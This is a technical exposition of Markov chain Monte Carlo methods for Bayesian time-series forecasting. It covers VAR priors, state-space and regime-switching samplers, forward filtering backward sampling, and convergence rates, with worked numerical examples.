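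Forecasting from a GARCH model uses simulated paths as before. One step ahead, the parameters and the data determine the variance, and the forecast given the parameters is normal if the shocks are. Two steps ahead, the variance also depends on tomorrow's return, which is unknown. With $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.85$ and a variance of 1 tomorrow, a return of zero tomorrow gives a variance of 0.90 the day after, and a return of −3 gives 1.80. Mixing over such paths produces a distribution with fatter tails than any single normal curve. The forecaster can still simulate each path up to the day before the target date and average the conditional normal densities for the last step.

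### Vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each of $m$ series, and every equation contains $p$ lags of all the series. With a constant, each equation has $k=mp+1$ coefficients. $\Gamma$ is the $k\times m$ matrix of all the coefficients, $Z$ is the matrix of lagged values, and $\Psi$ is the covariance matrix of the shocks.

The conjugate prior here is the normal-Wishart. It gives $\Psi$ an inverse-Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the inverse-gamma, and makes $\Gamma$ normal given $\Psi$. The posterior has the same form, so the forecaster doesn't need a Markov chain. As Karlsson explains, the forecaster draws $\Psi$ from its marginal posterior, draws $\Gamma$ given that $\Psi$, and simulates a future path. Each repetition is independent of the others.

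This convenience restricts the prior, because the prior covariance matrix of the coefficients in one equation has to be proportional to that in every other equation. Economists who used VARs often wanted a prior without this restriction, such as the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman introduced in 1979. In that prior, each series roughly follows a random walk, and a series' own lags matter more than the lags of other series. With the settings that suited Litterman's data, and two series of similar scale, the prior standard deviation is 0.2 for the coefficient on a series' own first lag and 0.04 for the coefficient on the other series' first lag. In a two-variable model of inflation and output, lagged inflation should therefore have a loose prior in the inflation equation and a tight one in the output equation. The normal-Wishart prior doesn't allow this, because making the prior on lagged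 inflation tight in one equation makes it tight in both.

Litterman kept the prior and simplified everything else to save computing. He estimated each equation separately, treated the shock variances as known and the shocks as uncorrelated across equations, and forecast by plugging in the posterior means. Gibbs sampling made it possible to drop these simplifications while keeping the flexible prior. With a normal prior on the coefficients and an independent inverse-Wishart prior on $\Psi$, each sweep has two blocks:

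1. Given $\Gamma$, compute the residuals of all the equations and draw $\Psi$ from an inverse-Wishart distribution.
2. Given $\Psi$, draw all $mk$ coefficients together from a normal distribution whose precision matrix is the prior precision plus $\Psi^{-1}\otimes Z'Z$.

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ puts a copy of $Z'Z$ in the matrix for every pair of equations, multiplied by the matching element of $\Psi^{-1}$. After each sweep past the burn-in, the program simulates a path as in the univariate case.

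The coefficient draw takes the most computation because it requires factorising an $mk\times mk$ matrix in every sweep, and the work grows with the cube of $mk$. Under the conjugate prior, this matrix splits into an $m\times m$ piece and a $k\times k$ piece, and the $k\times k$ piece never changes. The table gives rough times for 10,000 draws from a VAR with four lags on a machine that does ten million arithmetic operations a second, a plausible speed for an early 1990s workstation. The Gibbs column includes only the time for the factorisation.

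| Series | Coefficients | Two-block Gibbs sampler | Direct draws, conjugate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 20 seconds | under 1 second |
| 7 | 203 | 46 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 20 | 1,620 | 16 days | about 3 minutes |

So a forecaster with three series could choose the prior on its merits, while one with twenty series practically had to accept the conjugate prior or go back to Litterman's shortcuts. Testing forecasts made the problem worse, since re-estimating the model at forty past dates means running the sampler forty times. Karlsson adds that inverting such a large matrix can be numerically unstable.

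The evidence on the Gibbs sampler is favourable for models of moderate size. In 1997, Kadiyala and Karlsson compared it with importance sampling on a two-variable model of Swedish industrial production and unemployment and on a seven-variable model by Litterman. According to Karlsson, the Gibbs sampler was more efficient, especially in larger models, and converged so quickly that a few hundred sweeps of burn-in may be enough.

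That advice assumes a posterior with a single peak. When the prior and the data favor very different coefficients, the posterior can have two peaks, and the two-block sampler moves between them poorly. Suppose the current coefficients are near the prior mean. The residuals are then large, so the sampler draws a large $\Psi$. A large $\Psi$ gives the data little weight, so the next coefficients also land near the prior mean. If the current coefficients are instead near the least-squares estimate, the residuals and $\Psi$ are small, the data get most of the weight, and the next coefficients stay near that estimate. A chain can remain at either peak for a very long time while its draws appear to have converged.

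## Samplers for models with hidden states

An ARMA or GARCH model contains unobserved quantities (past shocks or variances), but a program can compute them from the data once it has values for the parameters. In many other forecasting models, the hidden quantities change randomly, so the data and parameters don't fully determine them. Examples are the underlying trend of a sales series and whether an economy is in growth or recession. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly would be unsure where the trend is today, so the forecast has to average over the hidden quantities as well as the parameters.

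### Sampling the states along with the parameters

A state-space model consists of two equations:

$$x_t\sim p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\theta),\qquad y_t\sim p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta).$$

The transition equation, on the left, describes how the hidden state $x_t$ evolves, and the observation equation connects the state to the data. Each state depends on the past only through the previous state, and each observation depends only on the current state. The simplest example is the drifting-level model of West and Harrison. Its state is the level $\mu_t$, and its parameters are the variance $V$ of the observation noise and the variance $W$ of the drift.

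The likelihood of $\theta$ is an integral over every possible path of the states:

$$p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)=\int p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)\,dx_{1:T}.$$

With 200 observations, the likelihood is an integral over the hidden states in at least 200 dimensions, and a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for $\theta$ alone must recompute it for every proposal. If the observation and state equations are linear and all shocks are normal, the Kalman filter, the recursion used in the dynamic linear model, computes the integral exactly. Other models required numerical integration at each date. In *Partial non-Gaussian state space*, Shephard (1994) considered this feasible only if the state has at most two or perhaps three elements.

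Tanner and Wong's data augmentation avoids the integral by treating the states as the added variables. The joint posterior of the states and parameters is proportional to the prior times the product inside the integral, which is easy to evaluate. The sampler alternates between drawing the states and drawing the parameters, and a forecaster who wants only the posterior of the parameters ignores the sampled states.

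The parameters are often easy to draw. In the drifting-level model, every shock is known once a path has been sampled, since $v_t=y_t-\mu_t$ and $w_t=\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}$. The two variances then have separate inverse-gamma distributions, like the shock variance in an autoregression, and the forecaster no longer has to fix the ratio of $W$ to $V$ with a discount factor.

After each sweep past the burn-in, the program uses the current $\theta$ and $x_T$ to draw $x_{T+1}$ from the transition equation, then draws $y_{T+1}$ from the observation equation, and repeats both steps up to the forecast horizon. It can discard the earlier states, because they affect the future only through $x_T$. If a sweep ends with $V=2$, $W=1$ and $\mu_T=2.1$, the next observation is 2.1 plus a drift shock with variance 1 and a noise shock with variance 2. The next sweep has a different $\mu_T$ and different variances,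 so the simulated paths reflect uncertainty about both.

### Drawing one state at a time

Bradley Carlin, Nicholas Polson and David Stoffer published a general sampler of this kind in 1992. It updates the state at one date while holding all the others fixed, so statisticians call it a single-move sampler. The distribution it needs depends only on the two neighbouring states and the current observation:

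$$p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},x_{t+1},y_t,\theta)\propto p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\theta)\;p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,\theta)\;p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta).$$

The method is appealing because neither equation has to be linear and no shock has to be normal. To forecast, the program treats future observations as missing values, extends the path of states $k$ dates beyond the data, and samples the extra states with the rest. One of the article's two examples is a one-step forecast from a model in which both equations are non-linear and contain unknown parameters. MCMC forecasts of time series therefore go back at least to 1992, before the articles on autoregressions that Martin and colleagues consider the earliest.

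The sampler moves slowly in the plain drifting-level model. Given its neighbours, $\mu_t$ is normal with variance $1/(2/W+1/V)$ and a mean that is a weighted average of $y_t$ and the midpoint of the two neighbouring levels. With $V=1$ and $W=0.01$, a slow drift under noisy data, the midpoint has weight 200/201 and the observation 1/201. Each draw has a standard deviation of 0.07, whereas the posterior standard deviation of the level in the middle of a long series is about 0.22. If a whole stretch of the path is too low by 0.2, the sampler has to raise it one date at a time, and neighbours that are still too low pull each draw down.

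Shephard ran 1,000 copies of the single-move sampler on 23 simulated observations of such a series, starting each level at half the observed value. The average estimate was still changing after 250 sweeps and matched the correct answer only after about 1,000. The sampler converges more slowly as $W$ falls and does not converge at $W=0$, because each level must then equal its neighbours.

A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee good mixing. Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025), in *MCMC for State Space Models*, tested single-move updates with a well-chosen proposal on a model of changing volatility. The sampler accepted more than 99% of its moves in every run but still mixed poorly when the hidden state was strongly persistent.

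With $V=1$ and $W=0.01$, uncertainty about the last level contributes about 0.095 to a one-step forecast variance of 1.105, so sampling the level poorly has little effect on the forecast, as with $\phi$ in the AR(1). But for the average of the next twelve observations, most of the noise cancels out and uncertainty about the last level accounts for about 43% of the variance, so someone forecasting annual sales from monthly data would notice the slow sampler.

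### Drawing the whole path at once

If the state-space model is linear with normal shocks, the program can draw the entire path of states in a single step from its exact joint distribution. Chris Carter and Robert Kohn published the method in 1994, and so did Frühwirth-Schnatter (1994), in *Data Augmentation and Dynamic Linear Models*, who named it forward filtering, backward sampling. It rests on factorising the distribution of the path from the end:

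$$p(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T},\theta)=p(x_T\mid y_{1:T},\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid x_{t+1},y_{1:t},\theta).$$

The factor for date $t$ includes no observation after $t$ because later data depend on $x_t$ only through $x_{t+1}$, so they add no information about $x_t$ once $x_{t+1}$ is known.

For the drifting-level model, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the Kalman filter forward. At each date, store the mean $m_t$ and variance $C_t$ of the level given the data up to that date.
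2. Draw the last level $\mu_T$ from a normal distribution with mean $m_T$ and variance $C_T$.
3. Move back through $t=T-1,\dots,1$. At each date, set $B_t=C_t/(C_t+W)$ and draw $\mu_t$ from a normal distribution with mean $m_t+B_t(\mu_{t+1}-m_t)$ and variance $(1-B_t)\,C_t$.

The backward mean is a weighted average of the level estimated from data up to date $t$ and the level just drawn for date $t+1$. If $W$ is small, $B_t$ is close to 1 and the new draw stays close to the level at $t+1$.

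If $V=2$, $W=1$ and the level before the first observation has prior mean 0 and variance 1, then every filter weight is 0.5, every $C_t$ is 1 and every $B_t$ is 0.5. The table shows one draw of the path for the observations 2, 4 and 1. The program fills in the third column from top to bottom and the last two from bottom to top.

| Date | Observation | Forward mean $m_t$ | Mean of the backward draw | Value drawn |
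|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.1 |

The draw of the last level has variance 1, and the other two draws have variance 0.5. Running the backward pass again with the same parameters gives a new path independent of this one, however slowly the level drifts.

When the state has several elements, $m_t$ becomes a vector and the variances become matrices. Lopes's lecture slides, *NDLM* (2026), give the formulas for the general case. Frühwirth-Schnatter also proved that alternating between draws of the states and the variances meets Tanner and Wong's conditions for the convergence of data augmentation.

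Carter and Kohn found that their sampler, which draws all the states jointly, outperformed one that draws them one at a time. In the drifting-level model the joint draw adds little computation, because a forward and a backward pass together take roughly as much arithmetic as a pass of single moves. In larger models the work per date grows with the cube of the number of state elements, and the backward pass has to invert a covariance matrix at every date, which may have no inverse. For example, an AR(4) written as a state-space model has four state elements and only one shock, so the elements are partly copies of one another.

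Two later algorithms, called simulation smoothers, simplified the step of drawing the hidden states. Piet de Jong and Shephard (1995) drew the shocks and rebuilt the states from them, which requires smaller matrices when there are fewer shocks than state elements. James Durbin and Siem Jan Koopman (2002) simulated artificial states and data from the model, then shifted the artificial states by the difference between the state estimates from the real data and those from the artificial data. This gives an exact draw and requires little extra code in a program that already has a Kalman filter and smoother.

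Drawing the states jointly solves the problem of dependence among them, but the states and the parameters still depend on each other. Given a path of 100 levels, the draw of $W$ has a standard deviation of only about 14% of its mean, because the path almost determines it. The next path, drawn with that $W$, drifts about as much as the last one did. If the data allow $W$ to be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, the chain crosses that range in small steps. Changing the parameterisation can help, and Fearnhead and Sherlock treat it as a standard part of designing such a sampler.

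### Regimes that switch

In a regime-switching model, the hidden state, or regime, takes one of $K$ values, each with its own parameters. An economy might have one average growth rate in expansions and another in recessions. The regime follows a Markov chain with a $K\times K$ transition matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$.

Albert and Chib (1993), in *Bayes Inference via Gibbs Sampling of Autoregressive Time Series*, treated the unobserved regimes as missing data, one for each date, in autoregressions whose mean and variance shift between regimes. Given the regimes, the parameters have convenient conditional distributions, and the sampler also produces the posterior distribution of future observations. Sampling the regimes one date at a time needs only the two neighbours:

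$$\Pr(s_t=k\mid s_{t-1}=i,\,s_{t+1}=j,\,y_t)\propto P_{ik}\,P_{kj}\,f_k(y_t),$$

where $f_k$ is the density of the observation in regime $k$.

Samplers that update one state at a time are inefficient when regimes are persistent. Suppose each of two regimes continues with probability 0.98, and the chain currently has an unbroken expansion where there was really a ten-quarter recession. If each of those ten observations is three times as likely in a recession, together they favour the recession by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. The two extra switches make the recession path 2,401 times less likely under the prior, so the posterior odds are about 25 to 1 in its favour. But a single-move sampler has to begin with a recession of one quarter, which has odds of 800 to 1 against it. In Fearnhead and Sherlock's tests on a two-regime model, mixing depended mainly on the switching probability and was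 worst when switches were rare. Less informative observations also slowed the sampler.

The joint draw for regimes is the counterpart of forward filtering and backward sampling. Chib (1996), in *Calculating posterior distributions and modal estimates in Markov mixture models*, showed how to use it inside the Gibbs sampler, which replaces $n$ separate blocks, one per date, with one block. The forward pass alternates between a prediction and an update:

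$$\Pr(s_t=k\mid y_{1:t-1})=\sum_{l=1}^{K}\Pr(s_{t-1}=l\mid y_{1:t-1})\,P_{lk},$$

$$\Pr(s_t=k\mid y_{1:t})\propto\Pr(s_t=k\mid y_{1:t-1})\,f_k(y_t).$$

The backward pass draws $s_n$ from the last of these distributions. It then goes back through the earlier dates, setting each $s_t$ to $l$ with probability proportional to $\Pr(s_t=l\mid y_{1:t})\,P_{lk}$, where $k$ is the regime just drawn for date $t+1$.

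As an example with three dates, let growth be normal with variance 1 and mean $+1$ in an expansion or $-1$ in a recession. Expansions continue with probability 0.9 and recessions with probability 0.7, so in the long run the economy spends 75% of its time in expansion. With these means and variances, an observation $y$ is $e^{2y}$ times as likely in an expansion as in a recession. The forward pass for the observations 1, −0.5 and −1 gives:

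| Date | Observation | Probability of expansion before the observation | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

At date 2, for instance, the predicted probability of expansion is $0.957\times0.9+0.043\times0.3=0.874$, so the odds are 6.9. The observation multiplies these odds by $e^{-1}=0.37$, which lowers them to 2.55 and gives a probability of 0.72.

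The backward pass starts at date 3, where the program draws a recession with probability 0.73. If it does, the weights for date 2 are $0.719\times0.1=0.072$ for expansion and $0.281\times0.7=0.197$ for recession, so it again draws a recession with probability 0.73. If it does, the weights for date 1 are $0.957\times0.1=0.096$ and $0.043\times0.7=0.030$, and the probability of expansion is 0.76. The program therefore draws the path expansion, recession, recession with probability $0.731\times0.733\times0.76=0.41$. Listing all eight paths and applying Bayes' theorem directly gives the same figure. If the program had drawn an expansion at date 3, the probability of expansion at date 2 would have been 0.88 instead of 0.27, so the draw for date 2 takes later data into account through the state drawn for date 3.

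The forecast again uses only the last regime. Date 4 is an expansion with probability 0.3 if date 3 was a recession and 0.9 if it was an expansion. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives a 0.46 probability of expansion, so the forecast mixes two normal curves in nearly equal shares. Its mean is −0.08 and its variance is 1.99, about twice the variance of the shocks.

Given a path of regimes, each row of the transition matrix $P$ has a Dirichlet distribution, or a Beta distribution when there are two regimes. Its parameters are the prior's parameters plus the transition counts from the path. If the probability of leaving an expansion has a Beta(1, 9) prior, and the sampled path has 4 exits and 36 continuations, the next draw comes from a Beta(5, 45) distribution, whose mean is 0.10.

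Chib applied the method to counts of a fetal lamb's movements in 240 five-second intervals, using a model with a low-rate and a high-rate regime. He discarded 200 sweeps and kept 6,000, a modest amount of computation even for a 1996 desktop machine. In most of his examples, draws about ten sweeps apart were nearly uncorrelated.

The forward pass takes on the order of $nK^2$ operations, because each of the $K$ probabilities at each date is a sum over $K$ regimes. The backward pass takes on the order of $nK$, as does a sweep of single moves. With two regimes the difference is negligible, but with 20 the forward pass takes about 20 times as many operations. Fearnhead and Sherlock therefore think that single moves may be the better choice when $K$ is large and the regimes are only weakly persistent. They also describe a way to save time, proposed by Fearnhead in 2006, which is to run the forward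 pass once, at a good estimate of the parameters, and use backward draws from it as Metropolis–Hastings proposals in every sweep.

A large $K$ is not unusual in economics. In the best-known regime-switching model of US output, which James Hamilton published in 1989, growth depends on how far past growth was from the average for the regime at that time. The density of an observation therefore depends on the current regime and several past ones. A program can treat each possible sequence of these regimes as a single state, but two regimes and four lags make 32 states.

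### Outliers and level shifts

The normal distribution makes forecasts sensitive to a single strange observation. In the example with $V=2$ and $W=1$, the filter moves the level halfway towards every new value, even if that value is a typing error. Forecasters had wanted more robust models since at least 1976, when Jeff Harrison and C. F. Stevens proposed models in which each shock comes from one of several normal distributions. The exact answer requires a separate Kalman filter for each possible sequence of choices. With two choices and 100 dates, that is about $10^{30}$ filters, so Harrison and Stevens had to approximate.

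Shephard, as well as Carter and Kohn, showed how to do the calculation without the approximation for conditionally Gaussian models, which become linear and normal once certain auxiliary variables are known. These variables might be variance multipliers, as for Student-t shocks, or indicators of which normal distribution each shock came from. The sampler alternates between drawing the whole path of states jointly given the auxiliary variables, by forward filtering and backward sampling, and drawing all the auxiliary variables jointly given the states. Given the states, the auxiliary variables are often independent across dates.

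Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ for ordinary observations and $10\sigma$ for outliers, which make up 5% of observations. If the current path leaves a residual of $2\sigma$ at some date, the probability that the observation is an outlier is 4%, and it rises to 94% for a residual of $4\sigma$. In sweeps where the indicator marks an outlier, the filter uses a noise variance 100 times as large and gives the observation almost no weight. Student-t noise reduces the weight more gradually. With 4 degrees of freedom and a residual of $5\sigma$, the sampler typically multiplies the noise variance by about 6, which in the example with $V=2$ and $W=1$ reduces the filter's weight on the observation from 0.5 to about 0.15.

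To test the sampler, Shephard simulated 200 observations of a slowly drifting level with Cauchy noise, which is Student-t noise with 1 degree of freedom and produces enormous outliers. He ran 250 copies each of the single-move sampler and the joint one. The joint sampler's estimates were almost exact after five sweeps, whereas the high correlation between neighbouring levels slowed the single-move sampler. The model suits the joint sampler because the levels depend strongly on one another but only weakly on the variance multipliers, which are drawn in a separate block.

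The same device handles level shifts if the large variance applies to the drift shock. Forecasts depend on whether an unusual value is an outlier or a level shift. Suppose a series has been near 10 for years and the latest value is 16. If 16 is an outlier, the next value will be near 10, and if the level has shifted, it will be near 16. One observation isn't enough to tell which it is. Some of the sampler's sweeps treat 16 as an outlier and others treat it as a level shift, so the forecast distribution has two peaks. Its mean might be 13, which is unlikely under either explanation.

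Alternating between drawing indicators and drawing states can also fail when the level shifts. Suppose the level is constant except at rare shifts. If the current indicator for a date is "no shift", the next path drawn has the same level before and after that date. A normal shock has probability zero of being exactly zero, so given this path, the indicator must again be "no shift". The chain can therefore never add a shift, yet its draws look stable. Giving the level a tiny drift variance between shifts makes the chain converge in principle, but very slowly.

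Carter and Kohn dealt with this in 1996 by drawing each indicator given the other indicators and the data, with the states integrated out. Rerunning the Kalman filter for every indicator would make the computation grow with the square of the length of the series, so they found a recursion that keeps it proportional to the length. Their sampler was often much more efficient than the alternating one, and it could solve problems on which the alternating sampler did not converge at all.

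Many models are conditionally Gaussian. Shephard's examples include a version of the stochastic volatility model and a trend in output whose slope switches between two values. He also warned that the method can be slow when the two blocks depend strongly on each other, as they may if two hidden series are multiplied together.

### Why strongly non-linear models stayed hard

If the equations are non-linear and no auxiliary variable makes them linear, the states cannot be drawn jointly from their exact distribution. For such models Carlin, Polson and Stoffer had used rejection sampling within the single-move scheme. The program draws a candidate from a simpler distribution and keeps it with a probability that corrects for the difference between that distribution and the target, repeating until it keeps one. Some constant multiple of the simpler density has to lie above the target density everywhere.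 In some models no such constant exists, and in others the program rejects almost every candidate.

Geweke and Tanizaki (2001), in *Bayesian Estimation of State-Space Models Using the Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm within Gibbs Sampling*, replaced the rejection step with a Metropolis–Hastings step for each state, which works for practically any state-space model. *Nonlinear state-space modeling of fisheries biomass dynamics using Metropolis-Hastings within Gibbs sampling* applied the same method to fish stock assessment.

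Geweke and Tanizaki tested four kinds of proposal on five models, with 1,000 simulated series of 100 observations for each setting. The choice of proposal hardly mattered on most of the models, but the exceptions included one of the simpler ones, which had an ARCH state (a state whose variance depends on its own previous value). When that model's true parameter was 0.9, most proposals gave an average estimate of 0.70 to 0.74. One proposal gave 0.85 but estimated the states less accurately, and Geweke and Tanizaki concluded that it was too narrow to cover the posterior.

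The hardest of the five was the non-linear growth model, a standard test case that Carlin, Polson and Stoffer had also used:

$$x_t=\delta_1x_{t-1}+\frac{\delta_2x_{t-1}}{1+x_{t-1}^2}+\delta_3\cos\{1.2(t-1)\}+\eta_t,\qquad y_t=\frac{x_t^2}{20}+\varepsilon_t .$$

The true coefficients are 0.5, 25 and 8, and the two shocks have variances 10 and 1. Because the observation depends on the square of the state, $y_t=5$ fits $x_t=10$ and $x_t=-10$ equally well, and only the neighbouring states can help determine the sign. If $x_{t+1}$ equals its conditional mean given $x_t=10$, its density is about 70,000 times lower given $x_t=-10$. A single-move sampler that starts with the wrong signs over several dates would have to correct them one at a time, and each correction is nearly impossible while the neighbours are still wrong.

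The estimates for $\delta_3$ were poor. The true value was 8, but the averages over the 1,000 series ranged from 1.35 to 2.8, depending on the proposal. Every version of the sampler has the same posterior as its target, so these averages should agree, but they differ by a factor of two. Too little data does not explain the error, because 100 observations would determine $\delta_3$ to within about 0.45 if the states were known. The most likely explanation is that the chains were stuck near wrong sequences of signs. Geweke and Tanizaki judged that their chains had converged, because a burn-in of 3,000 sweeps gave almost the same results as one of 5,000, and because the chains accepted between 19% and 81% of proposals on this model. But a chain that is stuck after 3,000 sweeps gives the same answer after 5,000.

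Tanizaki (2000), in *Nonlinear and Non-Gaussian State Estimation*, had already reported that these samplers can perform badly on strongly non-linear or non-normal models, and attributed this to the slow convergence of the Gibbs sampler. He also noted that MCMC takes much more computation when the state at each date must be estimated only from data up to that date, as a forecaster needs when testing a model on past data. Each date requires its own chain, so 100 dates take 5,050 state updates per sweep in total, compared with 100 for a single chain over the full series.

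The extended Kalman filter, which replaces the non-linear equations with linear approximations, is fast. But in the ARCH test with a true parameter of 0.9, its state estimates had a typical error of 0.64, even though it used the true parameter. MCMC had to estimate that parameter, and its typical error was 0.53 with most proposals.

Fearnhead and Sherlock still recommend drawing the whole path of states from its exact distribution when the model allows it, as linear models with normal shocks and models with a finite number of regimes do. When only the observation equation prevents this, they suggest updating blocks of neighbouring states with proposals from a normal approximation. When neither method works, they turn to particle MCMC, which Christophe Andrieu, Arnaud Doucet and Roman Holenstein introduced in 2010. It uses a particle filter, which updates a weighted set of simulated states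 at each observation, to propose a whole path or estimate the likelihood. Before the mid-2000s, forecasters had no comparable general method for drawing a whole path in a strongly non-linear model.

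## What theory says about convergence and its speed

Under mild conditions, a correctly built chain eventually converges to the posterior, but for most models nobody can calculate how many sweeps that takes. No theorem therefore rules out failures like those of Geweke and Tanizaki's samplers on the non-linear growth model.

### When averages of the draws converge

Roberts (2023), in the *Milestones in Computational Statistics* lecture, recalls that the paper he and Adrian Smith read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1993 had some basic convergence theory in an appendix. Tierney (1994), in *Markov Chains for Exploring Posterior Distributions*, gave a fuller account, using general Markov chain theory to obtain laws of large numbers, central limit theorems and convergence rates for posterior simulation.

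The main requirement is that the chain leaves the posterior unchanged, which Gibbs and Metropolis–Hastings steps do by construction. The chain must also be able to reach every region that has positive posterior probability, wherever it starts. Roberts and Rosenthal (1998), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, give an extreme example of failure, in which two unknowns are always equal under the posterior. A Gibbs sampler that draws each unknown given the other gets the same value every time, so it never moves. The level-shift sampler that could never add a shift failed for the same reason.

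Finally, the chain must not cycle. A chain that goes from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 spends a third of its time in each state, but its position after 300 steps still depends on where it started. Gibbs and Metropolis–Hastings samplers hardly ever cycle, according to Roberts and Rosenthal's *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (2004).

Under these conditions the ergodic theorem applies. From almost any starting value, the average of any quantity over the sweeps converges to its posterior mean, provided that mean is finite. If the quantity is the density of $y_{T+1}$ given the parameters, the average converges to the predictive density.

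Under a further condition, a central limit theorem holds, so for large $M$ the error of an average over $M$ draws is approximately normal, with variance proportional to $1/M$. The usual condition is geometric ergodicity, which means that the distance between the chain's distribution after $n$ steps and the posterior shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^n$ for some $\rho<1$.

Roberts and Rosenthal's 1998 article shows what can happen without geometric ergodicity. The target was an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the proposals came from an exponential distribution with mean 0.2, regardless of the current value. About 5% of the target lies above 3, but the sampler proposes a value that high only about once in three million steps. If it reaches 3, it stays there for about 34,000 steps on average. In 55 runs of a million steps each, most averages were well below 1, while a few runs got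 stuck at high values. One run looked settled and gave an average of 0.812. With proposals that were far too wide (a mean of 100), the sampler was geometrically ergodic with $\rho=0.99$, and the averages clustered around 1. Importance sampling has the same weakness when its proposal is too narrow.

### What a dependent draw is worth

Let $r_k$ be the correlation between draws $k$ sweeps apart. For a long run, the variance of the average of $M$ draws of a quantity $h$ is approximately

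$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar h)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{M}\left(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}r_k\right).$$

The term in brackets is the inefficiency factor, which equals 1 for independent draws and $(1+r)/(1-r)$ when the autocorrelations decay geometrically, so that $r_k=r^k$. For the simulation variance of a posterior mean to be 1% of the posterior variance, the number of draws must be 100 times the inefficiency factor.

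The simplest case has two unknowns, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Given $\theta_2$, the sampler draws $\theta_1$ from a normal distribution with mean $\rho\theta_2$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, and then draws $\theta_2$ given $\theta_1$ in the same way. Substituting one draw into the other gives

$$\theta_2^{\text{new}}=\rho^2\,\theta_2^{\text{old}}+\text{a normal shock with variance }1-\rho^4 .$$

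So the output of the Gibbs sampler is itself a first-order autoregression, with coefficient $\rho^2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Lag-one autocorrelation $\rho^2$ | Inefficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,000 |

At $\rho=0.99$ each draw typically falls only about 0.14 posterior standard deviations from its conditional mean, and 100 draws give about as much information as one independent draw. Burn-in is also longer, because a chain that starts 10 standard deviations from the centre needs about 230 sweeps before its expected value is within 0.1 standard deviations of it.

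### One state at a time in a persistent series

Pitt and Shephard (1999), in *Analytic Convergence Rates and Parameterization Issues for the Gibbs Sampler*, worked out the corresponding rate for a single-move sampler. In their model, the state follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$ and shock variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecaster observes it with noise of variance $V$. They treated the parameters as known.

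The formula comes from the conditional mean of one state. When the sampler redraws $x_t$, the mean of the draw puts weight $\phi/(1+\phi^2+\sigma^2/V)$ on each of the two neighbouring states. For a long series the convergence rate is the square of their combined weight:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{4\phi^2}{(1+\phi^2+\sigma^2/V)^2}.$$

In the drifting-level example, with $V=1$ and $W=0.01$, the combined weight was 200/201, so the rate is 0.990. About 8% of the starting error should remain after 250 sweeps and practically none after 1,000, which agrees with Shephard's results from 1,000 copies of the sampler.

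Kim, Shephard and Chib (1998), in *Stochastic Volatility*, applied the formula to the stochastic volatility model, in which the variance of a series follows a hidden random process. The return is $y_t=\varepsilon_t e^{h_t/2}$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal and the log variance $h_t$ follows a first-order autoregression. Squaring and taking logarithms gives $\log y_t^2=h_t+\log\varepsilon_t^2$, which is a hidden state plus noise with variance 4.93. The noise is not normal, so the formula gives only an approximate rate.

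For 946 daily changes in the sterling–dollar exchange rate from 1981 to 1985, the estimates were $\phi=0.978$ and $\sigma=0.158$, which give a convergence rate of 0.9943. If the whole path of log variances is too high by 1, a full sweep leaves it too high by 0.994 on average. The inefficiency factor is $(1+0.9943)/(1-0.9943)$, or about 350, which is within the range that Kim and colleagues measured from the sampler's output. By the 1% rule, the forecaster needs 35,000 sweeps, or about 33 million draws of single states.

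The sampler is slow because a single daily return contains very little information about that day's variance. The observation gets a weight of only 0.26% in each draw, and the neighbours get almost all the rest. The next table varies $\phi$ and keeps the overall variance of $h_t$ at its sterling value.

| $\phi$ | Days for a volatility shock to halve | Rate | Inefficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
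| 0.8 | 3 | 0.906 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.966 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.986 | 140 |
| 0.978 | 31 | 0.994 | 350 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.998 | 830 |

The last rows are the most relevant to forecasters. With $\phi=0.8$, only a third of a volatility shock remains after five trading days, so today's volatility predicts next week's poorly, whereas with $\phi=0.978$, 89% remains. The persistence that makes a series forecastable also strongly correlates each hidden state with its neighbours, so a single-move sampler takes tiny steps.

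These factors describe the path's overall level, its slowest-moving feature, and other quantities may mix faster. Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Sköld (2007), in *A General Framework for the Parametrization of Hierarchical Models*, consider a rate of 0.9 or even 0.99 good enough for most practical purposes. That seems right for a single fit on a 2007 computer, but less so for a test of forecasts, which requires re-estimating the model at several hundred past dates.

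### Drawing correlated unknowns together

In the two-variable example, drawing $\theta_1$ from its marginal distribution and then $\theta_2$ given $\theta_1$ makes successive pairs independent for any $\rho$. In 1994 Jun Liu, Wing Hung Wong and Augustine Kong showed more generally that grouping unknowns in a Gibbs sampler usually makes it more efficient. Shephard and Pitt (1997), in *Likelihood analysis of non-Gaussian measurement time series*, credit this result with motivating much of the work on joint sampling of states. Forward filtering, backward sampling is the ideal case for time series, since with known parameters it replaces a rate of 0.99 with a rate of zero.

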